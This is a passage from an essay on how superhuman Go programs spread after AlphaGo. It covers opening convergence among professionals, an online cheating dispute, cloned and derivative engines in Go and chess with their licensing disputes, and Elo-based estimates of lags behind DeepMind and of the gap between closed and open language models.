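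*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) shows how common such memorised sequences may have become. The study compared the first eight moves in each corner across almost 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. For about 15 years the four most popular sequences made up 8–13% of the total, but after public programs appeared their share rose to 37%. The sequence that became the most popular rose from almost never occurring to 18.7%.

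The sum of the squares of all the sequences' shares, a standard measure of concentration, also rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to a drop from 200 equally popular sequences to 20. Professionals were thus playing new moves while becoming more like each other in their play. The best-ranked tenth of players converged most, with ten sequences making up 66.8% of their corner play in 2021, compared with 52.6% for the lowest-ranked tenth.

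Later in the game there was much less to copy, and play improved much less. The 2026 essay's claim that all the improvement comes before move 60 is probably too strong, given the results of the earlier study of move quality by Choi and colleagues. Younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. If it had all come from the first 30, the average over 180 would have been 0.203 × 30 / 180, or 0.034. The remainder works out to about 0.02 points per move after move 30, a tenth of the improvement in the opening. Professionals had superhuman programs at home by 2018 but did not come close to playing like them.

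### Accusations of cheating

Strong programs on home computers also made it possible to cheat in online games. The best-known early case was in the Pandanet Go European Team Championship, in which national teams play over the internet. In November 2017 an Italian player beat an Israeli opponent, and the Israeli team protested. On 25 March 2018 the referee ruled that the Italian had used Leela during the game. The player forfeited all his games of that season and was banned for that season and the next (Pandanet, 2018).

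The league manager explained the evidence in a statement that a player quoted in the forum thread *Decision* (2018). He checked moves 50 to 150 and counted a move as similar to Leela's if it was among the program's first three choices and at most 5% worse than the best. In the disputed game, 49 of the Italian's 50 moves (98%) met this test, compared with 70–80% of his moves in games played in person.

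Other players ran Leela themselves and found the test unconvincing. Uberdude checked part of one of his own games and found 89% similarity for his opponent. Another forum member calculated what would happen if an honest player matched Leela with that probability on every move. The chance of exactly 49 matches in 50 moves would be

50 × 0.89⁴⁹ × 0.11 ≈ 1.8%

With 60 games in the first three rounds, one would expect about one such result without any cheating. At 80% similarity, however, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,600, so the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate. The 89% estimate was shaky because it came from only about 19 moves. A stronger objection was that the officials examined the game because someone already found it suspicious, rather than picking it at random. The Italian was also said to have trained with Leela for two years, which could have made his moves more like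 Leela's. *Decision* reports a check of another of his games, in which his opponent played Leela's first choice in 68% of moves and he did so in 62%.

The appeals commission reversed the ruling on 18 May 2018. In Pandanet's *Decision on the Italian Appeal*, it accepted that the league manager had acted in good faith but found that the analysis had weaknesses and did not prove the player had broken any rule. It also advised the European Go Federation to consider recording players on camera in online tournaments. For the next season, every player had to declare that they would not use outside help.

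The case is good evidence that strong programs were available, even though nobody proved any cheating. Neither side doubted that a player at home could have used a program strong enough to help against leading Europeans. Uberdude downloaded the same version, Leela 0.11, to a poor laptop, where it searched about 30,000 positions in ten seconds. But this version was not superhuman, so the case is evidence of when strong programs spread, not of when superhuman ones did.

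By April 2018, many Chinese tournaments had stopped holding their preliminary rounds online because players at home could consult a program, Sixth Tone reported. At one amateur event, officials explicitly banned computer help after they suspected a player whose earphones led to a phone in his breast pocket.

By 2020, ordinary players could easily get superhuman programs. A teacher who started at an online Go school that year estimates in the 2026 essay that about half the students used a program in at least one game and a tenth did so regularly, although the school's league had no ratings or prizes. The estimate covers one school and relies partly on the teachers' judgement of which games were too good to be the students' own. But some students admitted using a program, and explained that they usually had it open on a second screen anyway and looked at it when they were stuck.

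## Reused network weights and disputes over cloning

Developers as well as players could download Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. In December 2018 the program Rn came second at AI Ryusei with the help of Leela Zero's network, and Leela Zero had by then learned partly from games played by ELF's networks. A program that uses code, weights or training data from another program is called a derivative engine. Such engines make superhuman programs harder to count, because several entrants in a tournament may derive from the same training.

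### Ways to build on another program

The oldest way to reuse another program's work is to copy its code. SAI's developers started with a copy of Leela Zero's code and added support for any komi. Copying the code saved them a lot of programming but gave them none of Leela Zero's playing strength. They trained their own networks on a university's computers and warned on their project page, CuriosAI, that SAI would be "quite weak for many months" on the full board.

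By contrast, a program that copies trained weights plays well at once. Leela Zero reads its network from a separate text file, and the network can have any number of blocks and filters as long as it follows the design in the AlphaGo Zero paper. According to Leela Zero's introduction, anyone who obtained AlphaGo Zero's weights could use them in the program. Nobody did, but ELF's network followed the same paper, so users could convert Facebook's weights and run them in Leela Zero, which they called LeelaElf. David Wu tested ELF's second network this way for *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, and a player in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released* linked to games on Leela Zero's server between that network and Leela Zero's network 204. Leela Zero can't run KataGo's networks because they have different inputs and outputs.

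A developer can also train a new network on another program's games. Besides the moves, Leela Zero's training files give the eventual winner and, for each position, the share of search visits that went to each of 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass). A network trained on these files learns to imitate the judgement of the program that played the games. A developer without such files can do the same by sending positions to a program and training on its output, a method programmers call distillation.

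Ordinary game records are a poorer source because they show only the move played. If the program picks its moves in proportion to their search visits, some recorded moves will not be the ones it rated highest. Hiroshi Yamashita suspected this was why his program Natsukaze had a weak policy network, rated only about 2,100 on the server CGOS, although it had learned from Leela Zero's games. Leela Zero had begun to choose all its self-play moves this way, not just the first 30, and he thought this made its play about 1,000 Elo weaker. Rn's developer, Kensuke Matsuzaki, asked him what would happen with the raw training files instead.

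### How to tell where a program came from

The simplest evidence of reuse is an identical file. Programmers compare files by their hash, a short code computed from the contents, and two networks with the same hash are almost certainly the same network. Different hashes prove very little, because a reused network's file can change in several ways. According to ELF's release page, the weights called v1 are the original v0 after about 250,000 further training steps. Those steps presumably changed nearly every number in the file, yet v1 still depends on all the training behind v0. Converting weights to another program's format also changes the file. Someone who wanted to hide a copy could also renumber the network's filters consistently, which would change the file but not the network's outputs.

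Statistical tests can find less obvious similarities between two sets of weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether two language models were trained independently, although it doesn't show whether one was derived from the other or both from a common ancestor. The test also requires the weights of both models, so it can't be used on closed programs such as Fine Art and Golaxy.

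Another approach is to give both programs the same inputs and compare their outputs. This needs a baseline, because unrelated programs also agree to some extent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measured how similar unrelated models were and looked for pairs that were significantly more alike. In tests on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the models it identified as derived really were, and it found 80–90% of the derived ones. *TokenPrint* (2026) needs only 250 inputs per model and also works when models share no weights, but its comparisons are meant as leads for closer investigation. One could test Go networks similarly with a few hundred unusual positions. Without search, a network gives nearly the same evaluation each time, so a close match on every position would be strong evidence of shared weights.

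Tournament spectators usually have only the moves, which are much weaker evidence. Strong programs often choose the same move because it is good, and even two copies of one network can choose different moves. In *Analysis of Pro vs Elf with LeelaElf*, Uberdude used the converted weights to review one of ELF's games against a Korean professional. The two programs largely agreed on the professional's mistakes, but not on how bad each one was. LeelaElf missed one good move that ELF had played, so Uberdude repeated the search six times with 80,000 playouts. LeelaElf found the move every time, but one run took 18,000 playouts to find it and another took 35,000. Uberdude's reviews generally stopped at about 10,000, when at least two of the six runs would have shown a different move from ELF's, despite the shared weights.

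Shared mistakes are more revealing. Both programs overlooked the same killing move along the edge of the board, and there is no general reason for two separately trained programs to do so. However, a shared mistake suggests copying only if other networks don't make it. Many zero-style programs misread ladders, and KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF all lost to the ring attack, so sharing either weakness is not a sign of copying.

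### Derivative entries in Go

In practice, most of what outsiders know about derivative Go programs comes from their developers.

| Program | Source | What it used | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeelaElf | ELF OpenGo | weights | openly converted by users |
| SAI | Leela Zero | code | developers' statement |
| later Leela Zero networks | ELF OpenGo | self-play games | public training data |
| Rn, December 2018 | Leela Zero | network | developer's statement |
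| Natsukaze, December 2018 | Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo | game records, and ELF's policy network to prepare them | developer's statement |
| TSGo, April 2018 | AQ | unclear | forum posts |

Leela Zero had its own code and training run, but Wu writes that it also used data from stronger ELF networks at various points, which probably made it learn faster than it would have alone. The last several Leela Zero networks he tested were much stronger than ELF, so a program can become stronger than one it learned from.

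Rn combined Leela Zero's network with its own simulated games. The network had learned with a different komi from the one used at AI Ryusei, so Matsuzaki added the simulations, which could take the right komi into account. He confirmed this in Yamashita's thread and said the simulations did not seem to help when the network's komi was already correct. Most of Rn's strength therefore probably came from Leela Zero's training.

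Natsukaze, which came fourth, borrowed from more programs. Yamashita wanted its network to predict territory as well as moves, but many of Leela Zero's games had ended in resignation before the territory was settled. According to Natsukaze's entry statement, he used ELF's v1 policy network to continue those games until all the dead stones were off the board. He also planned to predict the winning chances for 41 different values of komi, an idea from CGI's developers. Ray finished fifth. Its developer wrote in the entry statement that he was considering using a network from Leela Zero, ELF or Minigo but would probably not have time.

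The organisers of AI Ryusei allowed all this. AI Ryusei's *Important changes* (2018) lists a new rule that let developers use other people's source code with permission, provided they added an "explicit unique contrivance" of their own. Under the full rules from Igo & Shogi Channel, all entrants, even those with entirely original programs, had to submit a summary that the organisers would publish. Developers who borrowed code had to name it and describe their addition there. The rule mentioned only source code, but Yamashita declared his training data as well. The organisers also gave a creativity prize to BSK, whose network had learned from 5,000 of its author's own games.

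TSGo, which finished fourth in Fuzhou in April 2018, is harder to classify. In the thread begun by Vargo, one member equated it with AQ, and Uberdude described it as based on AQ "but chinese flag". Neither said whether TSGo used AQ's code, its network or both. AQ did not play in Fuzhou under its own name, so the results there don't count it twice, but a tally of the strong programs of 2018 might. A few months later, Uberdude reported that Leela Zero was absent from the World AI Open and that a breakaway group was apparently entering as "Super Leela".

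A program with a new name can also come from an existing team. Triple-ize entered a later UEC Cup with a program called Kohada, and according to Nihon Ki-in's entry list, the team had previously been runner-up as GLOBIS-AQZ.

### From copied code to copied networks in chess

Chess programmers have argued about cloning for longer and more formally than Go programmers. The best-known early case concerned Rybka, a commercial program by Vasik Rajlich. Levy (2011), then president of the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), announced the association's verdict that June in *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships*. According to van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, in *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, the association found that Rybka was plagiarised from two other programs, Crafty and Fruit. It banned Rajlich and Rybka from future world championships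 and disqualified them from past ones.

Much of the argument was about the evaluation function. In ChessBase's *ICGA/Rybka controversy*, an interview with Levy, the ICGA maintains that the evaluation in Rybka 2.3.2a clearly came from Fruit 2.1. Rajlich replied that his source code was original and that he had only used "lots of ideas from Fruit". ChessBase's *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part four)* quotes this reply and attacks how the ICGA's report presented its evidence. The dispute was therefore over whether Rajlich had taken more than ideas. Go developers had less to argue about on this point because they could openly take ideas from DeepMind's papers.

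Neural networks made the question harder, because two programs can have the same code and still play differently. In 2018 Chessdom announced that two neural-network programs would play in season 13 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online event, for the first time. They were Leela Chess Zero, which had grown out of Leela Zero, and DeusX. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Deus X*, DeusX used Leela Chess Zero's engine with weights that Albert Silver had trained on games by other strong players.

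A Leela Chess Zero developer raised two objections to DeusX in the forum thread *TCEC season 13, 2 NN engines will be participating*. The first was that DeusX's original announcement had not mentioned Leela Chess Zero and gave the impression that Silver had written his own engine and training program. A later statement cleared this up. The second was that a new network in an existing engine might not be different enough to count as a separate entrant. The developer saw arguments on both sides of this question, because networks can differ greatly in strength and style.

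TCEC then divided a neural-network program into three parts (the training code, the network and the engine that runs it) and required at least two of them to be unique. DeusX did not meet the new criteria. The rule was harder to apply to AllieStein, which combined the engine Allie with the network Stein. A player in *Will TCEC need to rewrite their rules?* argued that AllieStein might have no unique part at all, since Allie contained important code from Leela Chess Zero and Stein had used some of that project's training code and data. Encyclopedia.pub lists different parts: the code that evaluates the network, the network itself and the search. Only the first came from Leela Chess Zero, so AllieStein passed. Whether AllieStein qualified therefore depended on how one divided the program and on whether borrowed training data made a network less original.

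Parts of Leela Chess Zero, too, still used code from Leela Zero or code derived from it, as Pascutto pointed out in *My failed attempt to change TCEC NN clone rules* (2019). Under the World Computer Chess Championship's simpler rule, quoted by Chess Programming Wiki, developers could include other people's code and data if they had a legal right to them and named the people and sources. The rule explicitly covers training data but does not specify how much of a program has to be new.

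### Stockfish against ChessBase

Silver later worked on Fat Fritz 2, sold by the German company ChessBase, and the dispute over that program went to court. Its engine was a version of Stockfish, the leading free chess program. In *Statement on Fat Fritz 2*, Stockfish maintainer VandeVondele wrote that ChessBase had changed only the engine's name, the list of authors and a few parameters, and had added new network weights. Stockfish's licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), allows such sales but requires the seller to provide the source code. According to VandeVondele, the matching code appeared only after his team complained, and ChessBase kept the weights proprietary.

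Stockfish's *Our lawsuit against ChessBase* also covers Houdini 6, which the developers identified as another modified version of Stockfish sold without disclosure. ChessBase recalled the Fat Fritz 2 DVD and stopped selling Houdini 6. The developers had meanwhile terminated ChessBase's licence, and they sued because the company continued to distribute Stockfish. Stockfish's *Public court hearing soon* (2022) reports that they had given the Munich court evidence of extensive copying in both products.

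At the hearing on 4 July 2022, the judge confirmed that the developers could terminate the licence but asked both sides to try to settle, according to *Chessbase, Stockfish Reach Settlement Over License Violation Claim*. They settled in November. ChessBase admitted that it had not complied with the GPL and agreed not to distribute products containing Stockfish until 7 November 2023, ChessTech's *Chessbase won’t have Stockfish for a year* (2022) reported. The developers would restore its licence after that date. ChessBase paid no damages, and each side paid its own legal costs. ChessBase also agreed to appoint someone to oversee its use of free software, and Software Freedom Conservancy's *Stockfish* (2022) announced that the non-profit would check the company's future source releases.

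According to Stockfish's announcement, the settlement also requires any network ChessBase offers for use with Stockfish to carry the GPL or a compatible licence. This was a real concession. A commenter in *SF vs ChessBase declared a draw* (2022) recalled that the open version of Fat Fritz 2 had come with a weaker network than the paid one. Because the case was settled, the court never had to decide whether the GPL applied to the network weights.

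### What the licences require

Leela Zero's code is also under the GPL. Anyone may change or sell it, but whoever distributes a copy, modified or not, must offer the source code and give the recipient the same rights. These duties apply only to distribution, so a developer who runs a modified Leela Zero on a private computer at a tournament, or behind a website, does not have to publish anything. The GPL therefore could not ensure that outsiders would learn of every derivative engine.

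The MIT and BSD licences are much looser, and let people put the code in a closed commercial product if they keep the copyright notice and licence text. The common three-clause BSD licence also forbids using the original developers' names to advertise the product without permission. Facebook released ELF's code and weights under a BSD licence, so a company could have sold a program built on ELF's network without publishing any of its own work.

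The legal effect of a licence on weights is less clear. Copyright protects works that people create, but training produces weights automatically, so they may have no legal author. If so, a copyright licence on them has little force, although contracts and laws on trade secrets or databases may still restrict copying.

Even if copyright protects weights, it is unclear how the GPL applies to them, because it was written for programs. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes. For a network, this could mean the weights, since developers can train them further, as Facebook did with ELF's v0. It could also mean the games and code needed to repeat the training. It is also unclear whether a network in a separate file is part of the program. Leela Zero's code can run many different networks, including Facebook's, so its code and networks are easier to treat as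 separate works than a network and engine sold as one product.

Training on another program's games is even further from copying. The GPL covers a program's output only if the output itself contains protected material, and a list of Go moves hardly does. Yamashita could therefore probably have trained Natsukaze on Leela Zero's games without incurring any obligations under Leela Zero's licence.

### Counting training runs instead of names

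AI Ryusei 2018 had 14 entrants, and at least two of the top four depended on Leela Zero's training. This is evidence that more developers had a strong program, but not that each of them could have trained one. A developer who downloaded a finished network could skip the self-play games, which are nearly all the work of training. Counting separate training runs is therefore a better way to estimate how many groups could reproduce DeepMind's result than counting programs. Runs that received outside help, as Leela Zero's did from ELF, need a note of when the help began.

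Closed programs are harder to classify, but dates can rule out some kinds of borrowing. Fine Art was giving top professionals a two-stone handicap in January 2018, when nobody had published superhuman weights, so its strength can't have come from a public network. Golaxy's wins in April came before Facebook and Tencent released their networks in May. Leela Zero's networks were already public and could beat strong professionals, but nothing suggests that Golaxy used them, and its additional outputs would have required further training even if it had. By the time of HanDol's wins around the end of 2018, several superhuman networks were free to download, and outsiders could not check NHN's account of its training without the program or its weights.

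## Measuring the lag behind DeepMind

The lag is the time between a milestone at DeepMind and an equivalent elsewhere. The milestone can be the first private success, the first public match or the publication of the method. The equivalent can be a private program, weights that anyone can download, or a program that a small team can afford to train. For superhuman Go, the lag ranges from six months to more than three years across reasonable choices of milestone and equivalent.

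| DeepMind's milestone | Equivalent elsewhere | Type of equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| first AlphaGo paper, January 2016 | Fine Art wins the UEC Cup, 19 March 2017 | private program | about 14 months |
| end of the Lee Sedol match, 15 March 2016 | Fine Art gives Ke Jie two stones and wins, 17 January 2018 | private program | 673 days |
| end of the Lee Sedol match | release of ELF OpenGo, 2 May 2018 | downloadable weights | 778 days |
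| end of Master's 60 wins, January 2017 | release of ELF OpenGo | downloadable weights | about 16 months |
| *Nature* receives the AlphaGo Zero paper, 7 April 2017 | release of ELF OpenGo | downloadable weights | 390 days |
| AlphaGo Zero paper, 19 October 2017 | release of ELF OpenGo | downloadable weights | 195 days |
| AlphaGo Zero paper | release of the KataGo network that passed ELF, 18 June 2019 | cheap to train | 607 days |
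| end of the Lee Sedol match | release of the same KataGo network | cheap to train | 1,190 days |

### What the different lags measure

ELF's release appears in four rows, with lags from 195 to 778 days. Of the 778 days after the Lee Sedol match, 583 had passed before DeepMind published the method that Facebook's team followed. The longer figure therefore measures how long the public had to wait for a superhuman program after DeepMind first demonstrated one. The 195 days measure how quickly a well-equipped team could use the published method. They even overstate the work involved, because the team started in January 2018 and needed about four months. (DeepMind's own announcement, by Silver and Hassabis, is dated 18 October 2017, which would make the lag 196 days.)

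DeepMind's lead is best measured from its first private success, but outsiders seldom learn that date. *Nature* received the AlphaGo Zero manuscript on 7 April 2017, according to the journal record in *AlphaGo second paper released*, so DeepMind presumably had a superhuman self-taught program by then, at least 390 days before ELF's release. AlphaGo Master, which used most of the same method, was already playing online in December 2016. The 40-day training run is harder to date, because DeepMind could have added its results after submitting the paper and before the journal accepted it in September.

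The end date of the lag is uncertain for private programs. Fine Art had probably become superhuman well before its handicap games of January 2018, so 673 days is an upper limit on its lag. ELF's date is firmer because, according to its release page, the network Facebook released on 2 May had played all but two of the April games against Korean professionals.

A program's lag behind a publication is informative only if its developers used that publication. Fine Art won the UEC Cup 214 days before the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, so its lag behind that paper would be negative. This doesn't mean that Tencent was ahead of DeepMind. Fine Art's developers had followed the 2016 paper, and DeepMind had AlphaGo Master by then.

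KataGo's row adds the resources needed for training to the comparison. On 18 June 2019, the forum member veikko (2019) announced the version from KataGo's second training run in *A new run of KataGo released*. KataGo's developer, David Wu, added in the thread that this version had reached the level of ELF's second network. A program that a small company could have trained appeared 20 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, compared with a little over six months for Facebook's.

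### Converting match scores to Elo

All these lags assume that the program at the far end is good enough to count as an equivalent. Matches between programs can test this if both are available. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference D gives

D = 400 × log₁₀(wins / losses)

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu reports a match in which KataGo won 246 of 400 games against ELF's second network. Both programs ran on a V100 graphics card with nine seconds a move. The conversion takes three steps:

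1. Divide wins by losses: 246 / 154 = 1.597.
2. Take the logarithm to base 10: log₁₀ 1.597 = 0.203.
3. Multiply by 400: 0.203 × 400 = 81 Elo points.

KataGo scored 61.5% against ELF over 400 games. The standard deviation of such a score is √(0.615 × 0.385 / 400), or 2.4 percentage points. Two standard deviations either way give a range of 56.6% to 66.4%, which corresponds to a lead of 46 to 118 Elo points. KataGo was almost certainly stronger than ELF under these conditions, but not by much.

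### ELF against Leela Zero

ELF's lead over Leela Zero in May 2018 was far larger. Facebook published three different scores for it, which are easy to confuse.

- **200–0.** Facebook withdrew this first score on 3 May because of the error in Leela Zero's time limit. The Elo formula gives no finite answer for a perfect score, because it would divide by zero.
- **198–2.** Tian and Zitnick replaced the first score with this one after rerunning the games with 50 seconds a move for both programs. Leela Zero used its default settings. The result corresponds to about 800 points.
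- **980–18.** This is the score in the paper by Tian and colleagues, who put the difference at about 700 points. The formula gives 694.

The last score comes from a set of games dated 3 May 2018. Both programs again had about 50 seconds a move. This time Facebook also ran Leela Zero's full tuning procedure, which adapts the program to the graphics card. Facebook left out two more games that hung during this tuning.

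The scores of 198–2 and 980–18 agree better than their Elo values suggest. If ELF's true win rate were 98.2%, as in the larger set, it would have about a 30% chance of losing no more than two of 200 games. Lopsided matches give imprecise ratings because the estimate depends on a few losses. Even with 998 games, the plausible range for the rating gap is about 630 to 800 points.

Leela Zero's users scheduled their own test of ELF, a match against the converted ELF network on the volunteers' computers, but cancelled it when that network lost badly, according to *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*. The conversion had gone wrong, and if nobody had noticed, the match would have made ELF look much weaker than it was.

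Facebook's score is still against only one opponent, the 15-block Leela Zero network of 25 April. Tian and Zitnick called it the strongest publicly available program at the time. If so, the best downloadable Go program improved by about 700 points in one day. The date used to measure the lag would therefore be nearly the same whether the required strength was just above Leela Zero's or close to ELF's.

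### Equal playouts or equal time

Leela Zero's volunteers then needed most of a year to catch up with ELF. The exact date depends on whether testers gave both programs the same amount of time or the same number of positions to search. Leela Zero's newer networks had 40 blocks, while ELF's had 20. On one player's computer, the larger network evaluated 851 positions a second and ELF's evaluated 1,677, so ELF could search about twice as many positions in the same time.

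The table lists the larger tests against ELF's second network that forum members reported. A "visit" is a playout through the current position, including playouts that the program kept from its search on the previous turn.

| Date | Leela Zero network | Conditions | Leela Zero's wins–losses | Elo difference for Leela Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 204 | equal visits | 60–34 | +99 |
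| March 2019 | 214 | 1,601 visits against ELF's 3,201 | 26–51 | −117 |
| April 2019 | 219 | 10 seconds a move each | 155–245 | −80 |
| April 2019 | 219 | 3 seconds a move each | 153–250 | −85 |
| April 2019 | 219 | 1,600 visits against ELF's 3,200 | 129–271 | −129 |

The February result is from *Elf OpenGo paper released* and excludes two games with suspicious early moves, probably caused by misconfigured computers. According to the same thread, ELF's previous network won only 33.5% of games against Leela Zero's network 200, again at equal visits. The March and April results are from *LZ's progression*. The forum member nbc44 ran those matches on two GTX 1080 Ti cards.

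At equal visits, Leela Zero had overtaken ELF by February 2019, about nine months after ELF's first release, but at equal time it was still behind in April. The difference between the February result and the ten-second match is 179 points. This is close to the expected effect of ELF's greater speed, since Tian and colleagues found that doubling the playouts made ELF about 200 points stronger. However, the two tests used different Leela Zero networks, so the close agreement is partly luck.

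Comparing networks at equal visits shows which one better guides a search of a given size. Equal time is the fairer test of when a stronger program reached ordinary users, because a player at home has one computer and limited time. The distinction also explains a complaint from November 2018, in the thread *so basically leela zero has made 0 progress in the last*. One reply said that an unofficial 40-block network had beaten network 157 by 337 games to 63, a lead of about 290 Elo points. But the same player warned that smaller networks get more playouts on the same hardware, so users could have noticed much less progress than that.

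Equal visits do not mean exactly equal computation either. In a log that nbc44 posted in *LZ's progression*, one search ended with 2.2 million visits, of which only 474,000 were new playouts. The rest carried over from earlier searching because the opponent had played a move the program predicted. A program that predicts its opponent well can therefore reach a fixed number of visits with less computation.

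Many other tests were too small to show which program was stronger. At 60 seconds a move, ELF beat network 214 by 15 games to 11. The forum member hoa803 calculated that this score is compatible with a true win rate from 38.7% to 76.7%, so ELF could have been anywhere from 80 Elo points weaker to more than 200 points stronger. If ELF had won the same percentage of about 160 games, its lead would have been fairly certain.

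A network's strength also depended on the software that ran it. When nbc44 ran Leela Zero's network 215 in two versions of the program, the newer one beat the older by 65 games to 41. That is a gain of about 80 Elo points without further training, although the plausible range is wide.

### How clearly KataGo passed ELF

KataGo's lead over ELF was also about 80 points, so it matters whether the result holds under other conditions. Wu played three matches of 400 games each against ELF running in its own software:

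| Conditions | KataGo's wins | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 playouts a move each | 239 | +69 |
| 9 seconds a move | 246 | +81 |
| 7.5 seconds a move, with faster settings for ELF | 254 | +96 |

KataGo won at equal playouts and at equal time, and with both short and long searches. Both networks had 20 blocks, so the choice between equal playouts and equal time mattered less than it did for Leela Zero. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the small increase from one match to the next may be due to chance.

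Other hardware could reverse the result. A player posted a game that KataGo had lost to ELF at 20 seconds a move. Wu, writing as lightvector in *A new run of KataGo released*, noticed that the player had not turned on settings that make KataGo much faster on some newer graphics cards. He estimated that hardware and software details could change a program's performance by up to a factor of two, which is "easily more than 100 Elo". He expected ELF to be slightly better on an older card. June 2019 is therefore a good date for when KataGo roughly matched ELF, but the claim that KataGo was stronger applies to the V100 that Wu used.

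A small error in this comparison would not change KataGo's row in the table of lags. Even if the June 2019 network had been 80 points weaker than ELF instead of 80 points stronger, a small team could still have trained a superhuman program by then. The row would be wrong only if KataGo had to match a much stronger program, such as the final AlphaGo Zero.

### Why nobody can date AlphaGo Zero's equal

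The rating of 5,185 is for the 40-block version of AlphaGo Zero. No outsider ever played this version or the 20-block one, and nobody outside DeepMind has the weights, so outsiders cannot run the kind of tests on either version that compared ELF, Leela Zero and KataGo.

The rating can't replace a match, because it belongs to DeepMind's own scale. Silver and colleagues calculated it from a tournament between versions of AlphaGo at five seconds a move. They fixed the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three older programs, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GNU Go, at the values from the 2016 paper. Outsiders could run some of these older programs, but they are too weak to be used to place ELF on the same scale. Crazy Stone is at about 1,900 on DeepMind's chart, nearly 3,300 points below AlphaGo Zero. By the Elo formula, AlphaGo Zero would lose about one game in 160 million against it. A program at 4,500 would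 also win every game in any match of practical length, so beating Crazy Stone can't show whether a program is as strong as AlphaGo Zero.

Ratings from different training runs are not directly comparable either. Tian and colleagues rated each of ELF's networks by comparing it with the one before it. When they compared networks saved every 25,000 training steps instead of every 50,000, the same final network received a higher rating. The rating also did not fall between steps 300,000 and 400,000, although a tournament among all the versions showed that ELF had become weaker. DeepMind's tournament avoided some of this inflation, but its highest ratings still depend on games between AlphaGo versions.

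Players also questioned what such high ratings meant. In October 2017, the forum member pookpooi converted them to KGS ranks, extended beyond the usual limit of 9 dan. He put AlphaGo Zero at 15 dan, the version that beat Lee Sedol at 11 dan, and Fine Art and DeepZenGo within one stone of that version. John Fairbairn objected in the same thread that a program could win every game by making only slightly fewer mistakes than its opponent. Elo measures how often a program wins, and two programs with the same Elo lead over humans might be able to give them different numbers of handicap stones. A program could therefore match AlphaGo Zero's win rate and its ability to give handicaps at different times.

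Tian and colleagues call ELF's second network "arguably comparable" to the 20-block networks in DeepMind's papers. This is plausible because the networks are the same size and the training methods are very similar. Facebook's run also used 20 million self-play games, four times as many as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. But the networks have not played each other, and the claim does not cover the stronger 40-block version of AlphaGo Zero.

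ELF's first network beat its Korean opponents 20–0, which puts it at least 317 Elo points above them with 95% confidence. The same calculation puts AlphaGo Master at least 516 points above the opponents it beat in 60 much faster games. Results against people give only these lower bounds, so they can't show which program was stronger.

ELF is easier to compare with the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 4–1 win corresponds to a lead over Lee of about 240 Elo points, though an estimate from five games is very uncertain. By May 2018 ELF was probably at least as strong as that version, and it ran on one graphics card, while AlphaGo had used 48 TPUs. The 778-day lag is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long other programs took to match that version's strength, as well as to reach superhuman play.

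Published results allow a rough estimate for the 40-block AlphaGo Zero. The 20-block version beat the Lee Sedol version 100–0, which implies, again with 95% confidence, a win rate above 97% and a rating lead of at least 607 points. The Lee Sedol version is rated 3,739 on DeepMind's scale, so the 20-block version should be rated about 4,346 or higher. The 40-block version was therefore at most about 840 points stronger than the 20-block one.

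KataGo's progress was almost as large. Its June 2019 network was about 81 points stronger than ELF's second network, and its last 20-block network, from June 2020, was another 737 points stronger, or 818 in total. If ELF's second network was as strong as the 20-block AlphaGo Zero, KataGo had nearly closed the largest plausible gap by June 2020, 32 months after DeepMind's paper. KataGo also had a stronger 40-block network by then. If AlphaGo Zero gained less than 840 points from its larger network and longer training, KataGo caught up sooner.

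This estimate depends on an untested assumption about ELF, and it adds rating differences from matches with different opponents and time limits. KataGo's 737 points may also overstate its progress, as comparisons within one family of programs often do. The forum member Bill Spight argued in *LZ's progression* that adding up such differences is worse than playing a direct match between the first and last programs. Only DeepMind could arrange such a match for AlphaGo Zero, if it still has the weights.

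## Measured lags between closed and open AI models

Outsiders never got to test AlphaGo Zero, but they can test most leading AI models as soon as they come out. The models compared here are large language models, which write text and code and can work through long tasks on their own. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights but sells access over the internet, so researchers can test it and an open-weight model on the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models between three and ten months behind the best closed ones.

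### From scores to dates

The usual method takes an open model's score, finds the first closed model that reached it and counts the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Raschka's worked example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot:

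1. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337.
2. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.
3. The lag at release was therefore 64 days.

By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so lags counted on release day make open models look closest to closed ones. Raschka's other release-day figures include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open model.

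*How far behind are open models*, from the WeirdML benchmark team, applies the same idea to 17 benchmarks separately. For each benchmark it sets thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measures how long after the first closed model an open model passed each one. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later, which is the same lag that Raschka found.

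Both methods can measure a lag only after an open model has caught up. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index, and no open model had matched it, so the length of that lag is not yet known.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its October 2025 average for the lag between closed and open models goes back to January 2023, while its May 2026 average covers only the first five months of 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) added an Epoch estimate for cyber tasks, which test how well a model can find and exploit security flaws.

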